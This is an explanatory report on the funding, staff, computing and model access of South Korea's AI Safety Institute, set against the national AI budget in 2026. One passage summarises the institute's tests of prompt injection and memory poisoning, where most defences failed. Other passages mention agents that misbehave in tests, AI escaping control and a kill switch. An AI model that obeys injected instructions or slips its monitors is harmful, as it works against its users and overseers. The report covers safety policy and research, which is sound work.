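| The institute's budget | ₩8.9 billion | ₩9.9 trillion, all ministries | about 1,100 to 1 | Other bodies' research, and most work on deepfakes and ethics |
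| Science ministry safety and trust (arithmetic) | ₩20.1 billion | ₩5.09 trillion, all the ministry's AI money | about 250 to 1 | Other ministries, and probably most cybersecurity |
| Science ministry safety and trust (arithmetic) | ₩20.1 billion | ₩2.85 trillion, performance and infrastructure | 141 to 1 | Other ministries, and probably most cybersecurity |

The amounts in the second column overlap, because the safety and trust budget presumably includes the institute's. Adding the media commission's two projects to the science ministry's safety and trust budget gives about ₩21.6 billion, or 0.22% of the whole AI budget. The true total is higher if other ministries also pay for safety work. Ryu Je-myung's breakdown of the ₩9.9 trillion doesn't list safety separately. He named ₩5.4 trillion for infrastructure, ₩2.4 trillion for the use of AI in factories and public services, and ₩1.4 trillion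 for training people, which leaves ₩0.7 trillion unlabeled.

Cybersecurity is the largest unresolved item. 서's account of the 2027 proposal divides the science ministry's AI budget into large projects, leading models, services and an "inclusive society", with no separate heading for safety. The leading models budget also funds AI models that specialise in security and technology that detects and blocks hacking by AI. Technology to fight deepfake crime is funded outside the ministry's AI budget, under a budget for regional development and social problems.

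Some of this could reasonably count as safety, because the institute tests whether models can help with hacking, and defending against such attacks reduces a risk it studies. The case is weaker for a security model, which is also a new AI product. Developing one would show that Korea can defend its networks, but not whether a chatbot is safe for the public.

The safety amounts are so small that the way projects are classified could easily change the outcome of the test. If the ministry classed one new ₩17 billion security project in the 2027 proposal as safety and trust, that budget would rise to ₩44.4 billion and the result against performance and infrastructure would pass 1, even though spending on the institute and its tests would not change. A future announcement of rapid growth in safety spending would need a list of projects to be convincing.

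The National AI Action Plan of February 2026 recommends that the science ministry raise investment in AI, quantum and other new security technology to about 3% of the whole research budget by the end of 2030. On the 2027 research budget of ₩39.4 trillion, 3% would be about ₩1.2 trillion, 43 times the proposed safety and trust budget. Much of that money would probably go to protecting networks from attack, with or without AI.

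The same plan gives safety work to bodies outside the science ministry's budget. The National Intelligence Service is to build a system by mid-2027 for red-teaming public-sector AI, together with private security companies and outside hackers. It is also to prepare for AI that helps people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Neither Lee's comparison nor the institute's budget would include the intelligence service's money, even though this work overlaps closely with the institute's tests.

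The ministry doesn't always get the security money it asks for. *"AI 해킹 관련 센터 운영 예산 반영 안돼" 지적에 배경훈* (안 and 서, 2026) reports that the ministry requested running costs for a new centre at the state internet security agency to manage weaknesses in software and networks. The government left the request out of the 2027 proposal when ranking its spending priorities. Lee Ju-hee raised this at the October audit, pointing to recent breaches at financial companies. She wanted the government to use advanced AI to continuously check more of the roughly 1,200 companies, in finance, health, energy and other fields, where it has judged that a breach would do wide damage. Bae said he would try to secure the money with the Assembly's help. Low growth in the final figures can therefore result from decisions above the science ministry as well as within it.

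Some safety measures hardly appear in any budget, even if they change how thousands of schools use AI. The Education Ministry told Korea JoongAng Daily that it had no new project on AI's harmful effects for 2027, but was preparing guidelines on generative AI for primary and middle schools. The science ministry and other ministries published ethical principles for AI in August 2026. Such measures cost little to write, and teachers or companies do most of the work of following them. These measures can't replace tests of a model's dangerous abilities.

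The National AI Strategy Committee publishes the list of AI projects, but Korea JoongAng Daily described it as an advisory body that can't compel ministries to follow its decisions. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's review gives it a stronger role. More than half of the committee's 13 legal functions concern promoting industry. Ministries, the budget ministry and the Assembly therefore have more direct control over how much goes to safety than the committee does.

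At the October audit, Lee Ju-hee asked whether the government was pressing only the accelerator, a phrase similar to one Bae had used three weeks earlier. 이데일리's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026) reported that the ministry would announce safety measures in December. Because the Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December, the ministry would have to pay for any new measures with money it already had or wait for a supplementary budget.

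## Is a shortage of money what holds the institute back?

A shortage of money is only one of four things holding the AI Safety Institute back. It also has few specialist staff, little computing power, and no access to the most advanced foreign models before their developers release them. It could get more staff and computing power for a tiny fraction of the AI budget, but it can't buy early access to the models.

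Legislators pressed the government on AI safety in October 2026, and the science ministry promised a national plan by the end of December. The plan had not appeared by 3 December, the day after the National Assembly passed the 2027 budget. The published summaries of that budget don't show whether the Assembly changed any safety funding.

### Money

The government has found money quickly for a related problem. Segye Ilbo reported that the science ministry proposed raising support for small firms' computer security from ₩3 billion to ₩50 billion in 2027. The increase alone is more than five times the institute's 2026 budget of ₩8.9 billion. The ministry could point to victims, since small and mid-sized firms suffered 6,991 of the 8,565 cyber incidents that organisations reported between 2021 and June 2026. The institute mostly looks for harm that hasn't happened yet, so its case for funding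 is weaker.

The British government, by contrast, announced a further £120 million for its AI Security Institute on 23 October, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is about ₩216 billion, or 24 times the Korean institute's budget for 2026, although the British money may cover several years. The government also pledged £100 million for a laboratory to detect biological threats.

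A small budget doesn't prove that a lack of money is holding the institute back. If it ended 2025 with money left over because it couldn't fill its posts, a larger budget would have changed little. Neither the ministry nor the institute has published how much of the budget the institute spent, so the argument that money is the main limit has to rely on what staff and computing would cost.

### Specialist staff

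The institute had six people testing models in September 2026, too few for the range of risks it covers. It is less clear whether it could hire more with more money. The best recent evidence on public-sector hiring comes from a different body, a science ministry unit set up in July 2026 to build AI services for the public.

That unit advertised 26 posts for AI specialists from the private sector. 서 reported in November that it had chosen 11 people, four had withdrawn, and it expected seven to start. The normal pay ceiling for 23 of the 26 posts was below ₩100 million a year. The recruitment company Wanted Lab put the average salary of Korean AI developers with more than 12 years' experience at ₩106.6 million in early 2025, and some staff at large companies earn about ₩200 million with bonuses.

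The unit's pay budget was also small, at ₩686 million for 2026 and 2027 combined. That would pay 26 people ₩100 million a year for about three months. Unless other funds cover part of the salaries, the ministry budgeted too little for the team it advertised. An opposition legislator, Kim Jang-gyeom, cited the empty posts as a reason to cancel the unit's whole ₩6.8 billion operating budget for 2027. An agency that can't recruit at the pay it offers may therefore lose funding instead of getting permission to pay more.

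The institute's position is somewhat better. Its researchers work for ETRI, so the civil service pay ceilings don't apply, and it nearly tripled its staff in its first half-year or so. Hiring 14 more testers at ₩200 million each would cost ₩2.8 billion a year, less than a third of its 2026 budget and about 0.03% of the ministry's proposed AI spending for 2027. But salaries that high would cause trouble inside ETRI, where other researchers would ask why the testers earned so much more.

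There may also be too few qualified people at any salary. Park Ji-hwan, who runs the AI reliability company ThinkforBL, told 김 that Korea has public programmes to train specialists in AI, chips and security, but none with a proper curriculum and practical work in AI reliability. His company sells such training, so he has an interest in making this claim. If he is right, the institute would mostly use extra money in 2027 to hire people away from other employers, and the number of testers would grow only after a training programme had run for some years.

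Kim Myung-joo, the institute's director, plans to leave specialist fields to private companies. This would ease the hiring problem, since companies can pay market salaries, but they would recruit from the same small group of people. They would also need customers, and so far Korean developers have little obligation to pay for outside tests.

### Computing and the sealed test facility

Computing is probably the easiest limit to remove, because the state already owns what the institute needs. In November 2026 Park Yun-kyu, head of the state IT promotion agency (NIPA), said that the GPUs the government had bought that year, equal to about 19,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, were arriving in stages. SBS's *모두의 AI, KTX 예매 등 에이전트 서비스 추가…안전장치 강화* (2026) also reported his view that state-bought GPUs had begun to ease the national shortage. One per cent of the 19,000 would be 190 GPUs, nearly five times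 the 40 or so that the institute's five servers probably hold.

Britain gives its institute priority access to public computers, and Korea could do the same without increasing its institute's budget. No public record shows that the institute has asked for a share of the state's GPUs or that the ministry has refused one. More GPUs would be of limited use to six testers, though, since people still have to design the tests and study what the AI did.

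AI agents are increasing the demand for computing. Kim Myung-joo said testers used to need a second AI only to mark a model's answers, but now need one to monitor what an agent does. People can't follow every step when an agent moves between several programs. The monitoring adds to the already higher cost of testing agents.

Agents also make testing riskier. Hürriyet Daily News noted that models from the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during tests. Kim Myung-joo has asked the government for a test facility cut off from outside networks, so that an agent that misbehaves can't damage other systems. The institute would equip it with computers and testing tools. Korean companies would share the facility, and small ones that can't afford their own would benefit most.

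Neither Kim Myung-joo nor the ministry has published a cost for the facility. As a rough illustration, suppose it had 100 GPUs. At about ₩112 million each, the price the ministry announced for its July 2025 purchase, the chips alone would cost ₩11.2 billion. That is more than the institute's whole 2026 budget and more than the ₩7.3 billion increase the ministry proposed for all safety and trust spending in 2027. If the ministry instead supplied 100 of the GPUs it has already bought, about 0.5% of the total, the remaining cost would be the building, the isolated network and the staff.

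The 2027 budget probably doesn't pay for the facility. The list of AI projects that 서 took from the September proposal includes a test bed to help Korean companies export data-centre technology, but no site for testing AI safety. Kim Myung-joo was still describing the facility as a request in late November, when the Assembly's review was nearly over. The ministry hasn't published a breakdown of the ₩27.4 billion for safety and trust, so that sum could include some planning money for the facility.

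### Access to models

Kim Myung-joo named access as the main problem still to solve. He told ZDNet Korea in November 2026 that developers don't invite the institute to test a new model just because it wants to, so Korea has to secure access through diplomacy and rules while the institute improves its methods. A developer that releases a model's weights no longer controls who tests it, but testing before release requires the developer's agreement or a law that compels it.

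At the final parliamentary audit on 23 October 2026, Kim Jang-gyeom asked science minister Bae Kyung-hoon whether the government meant to spend more than ₩4 trillion on matching Mythos, Anthropic's most advanced line of models, without access to it. Bae replied that Korea currently had no access and had to try to reach that level itself, according to Newspim. He said the ministry had begun planning its own frontier model (one that matches the world's best) in April because of Mythos.

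Building a Korean model would solve part of the problem. The state already tests the models in its foundation model competition, since it pays for the computing. Bae said the state might invest in the company that builds the frontier model, and as a shareholder or funder it could require testing before release. Researchers could also study the model's internals, which foreign developers rarely allow. But Koreans would keep using foreign models, and the institute would know no more about those than before.

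The new model would also strain the institute's computers. Bae compared the competition's models, which have 300 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to a frontier model of 2 trillion to about 10 trillion. At one byte per parameter, a single copy of the largest frontier model would need 16 servers with eight H100 GPUs each. The institute has five servers, so it would have to test the model on the developer's machines or the state's.

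Money helps an institute get access to companies' models only indirectly. Better staff and computing would help the Korean institute find serious faults before a company's customers do, which would give companies more reason to cooperate. The British institute tests the most powerful models before release, but it is hard to tell how much of that access comes from its large budget and how much from Britain's early start and its ties with American developers.

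Legal changes under discussion in Korea wouldn't settle this either. Lee Jeong-heon's proposal to make the institute legally independent would not oblige a developer to hand over a model. Kim Myung-joo has suggested a rule that would apply after an accident. It would require companies to report incidents abroad that also harm Korean users, and to share logs showing what a user asked for and what the AI did.

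### What legislators asked for in October

Two ruling-party members raised AI safety when the Assembly's science committee audited the ministry on 6 October. Lee Ju-hee criticized the 224-to-1 budget gap, and 박 reported a call for extra safety money as hacking and uncontrolled agents became more common.

Kim Woo-young used the institute's own research, which tested defences against three kinds of outside attack on AI systems: prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that the AI reads), tampering with stored information, and planting biased material in an AI's memory. Most of the defences failed. In the memory attacks, the AI's behaviour matched the attacker's aim more than 91% of the time. Newspim didn't name the systems, so the figure can't be applied to any particular product. The research still shows that a small team can produce results that legislators use.

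Kim Woo-young also cited warnings by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about AI escaping human control. Bae called Amodei's position contradictory because Anthropic had until recently been scanning used books from around the world to train its models. Bae said the important thing was to speed up AI development while writing good guidelines for safe use. He agreed that people need a kill switch, because an AI ordered to attack a website will keep looking for a way to do it. He thought Korea was well placed to lead international cooperation because other countries would find common ground with its AI Basic Act.

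In Newspim's account, Bae offered no money or staff for the institute. A kill switch is a reasonable demand, but it stops a system only after someone has noticed a problem. The institute's tests are supposed to find problems earlier.

At the final audit, legislators concentrated on hacking and the frontier model. Lee Jin-sook of the opposition People Power Party had checked 75 bodies under the ministry and found 15 where generative AI could reveal information that officials had blacked out, including students' personal data. Bae said that this would be serious if true, and argued that a Korean frontier model would help with defence as well as attack. According to Newspim, he also promised to check, with the interior ministry, the data and models behind public AI services such as welfare and care. Such checks are close to the institute's work, but he did not say who would do them.

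### The December safety plan

The ministry announced on 30 September that it was preparing a plan for a national AI safety ecosystem, provisionally called a "master plan". A working group of about 25 people was to meet from October, with members from the institute, three other public research and standards bodies, Korean and foreign AI companies and trade associations, as well as experts in technology and law. After hearing the group's views, the ministry would consult other ministries and finish the plan by December.

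According to ZDNet Korea, the draft has three strategies: building a national system for managing AI safety, improving the government's ability to respond to risks from the most advanced AI, and making AI safer in daily life. The second bears most directly on the institute. Lee Jin-su, the ministry official in charge of AI policy, said Korea had so far worked on a foundation for balancing innovation and safety, but now needed a stronger national capacity to deal with advanced AI. His statement is the clearest official acknowledgement that the present arrangements are too weak. The announcement gave no budget or staff numbers.

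On 2 December, Bae told reporters that a government announcement on cybersecurity was coming soon (SBS). He was answering a question about checking the country's computer systems after a series of hacks, so he was probably referring to a separate plan.

The Assembly has already fixed the 2027 budget, so any new money for the plan would have to come from a supplementary budget or from the part of the Future Fund that the government can redirect without a vote. The fund's rules determine whether that money could go to safety, and the ministry has not said it will use the fund this way.

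### What the Assembly changed

The Assembly raised the science ministry's budget slightly but cut the government's total research budget from ₩39.5 trillion to ₩39.4 trillion, according to Segye Ilbo's *과기정통부 2027년 예산 29.7조…정부 R&D 39.4조* (2026). These totals don't show whether the Assembly changed the ₩27.4 billion for safety and trust or the institute's budget, and no published source gives an enacted figure for either.

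Changes could have gone unreported in the news. The Assembly argues over items of this size. On 17 November its budget subcommittee postponed a decision on the AI service unit's ₩6.8 billion, which is about three-quarters of the institute's 2026 budget. The small Rebuilding Korea Party complained that such postponed items went to a smaller group that kept no minutes, and that the floor leaders of the two main parties settled the rest in private (조 (2026), in *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'*). If the institute's funding was among the postponed items, even the detailed budget documents would show only the result, not the reason.

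Article 57 of the constitution also limited legislators who wanted more money for safety, because it lets the Assembly cut a budget item on its own but requires the government's consent to increase one. Lee Ju-hee's criticism could therefore lead to a larger safety budget only if the government agreed.

### The case for a small institute

The institute advises companies and the government but can't block a product, and Kim Myung-joo says a Korean evaluation shouldn't add to companies' burdens. An institute with that role needs far less money than a regulator with inspectors and lawyers, so its ₩8.9 billion budget is less strange than it looks next to the AI budget.

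A second argument is that much safety work belongs inside the programmes that build AI, because the engineers who build a system usually know its weaknesses best. The ministry planned to spend ₩169.1 billion on cybersecurity research in 2027 as part of its work on Korean-controlled AI, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry seeks nearly $2.2 bil. in ICT research budget next year* (2026). That is 19 times the institute's 2026 budget, and the ministry can attach conditions to the money it gives the engineers. When the budget passed, industry and academics asked the state to buy more Korean AI, according to 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*. Officials could require a safety test before each purchase.

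The free chatbot service for the whole population is an early test of how well this works. The government planned to launch it on 15 December 2026 and to add agents in 2027 that can do tasks such as booking train tickets. On 26 November, NIPA officials were still discussing privacy, security and limits on the AI's behaviour with the three groups of companies that will run it. Park Yun-kyu admitted that such problems had received little attention in the early planning, and said he expected stronger measures after the criticism. The state did have influence over the companies, as the argument assumes, but began to use that influence late.

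This argument would be more convincing if the ministry listed the safety work inside each industry programme and its cost, and published whether the institute tested the chatbot service before launch and what the companies changed as a result. The institute could also repeat its attack experiments on state-funded services in a year. If the companies' defences still mostly failed, safety work inside the programmes would not be enough.

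The best evidence on the institute itself would be a record of the tests it wanted to run but couldn't, with the reason for each. If the usual reason was that a developer refused access, more money would do little. If the institute had access to the models but lacked people or GPUs, a few billion won a year would make a large difference.
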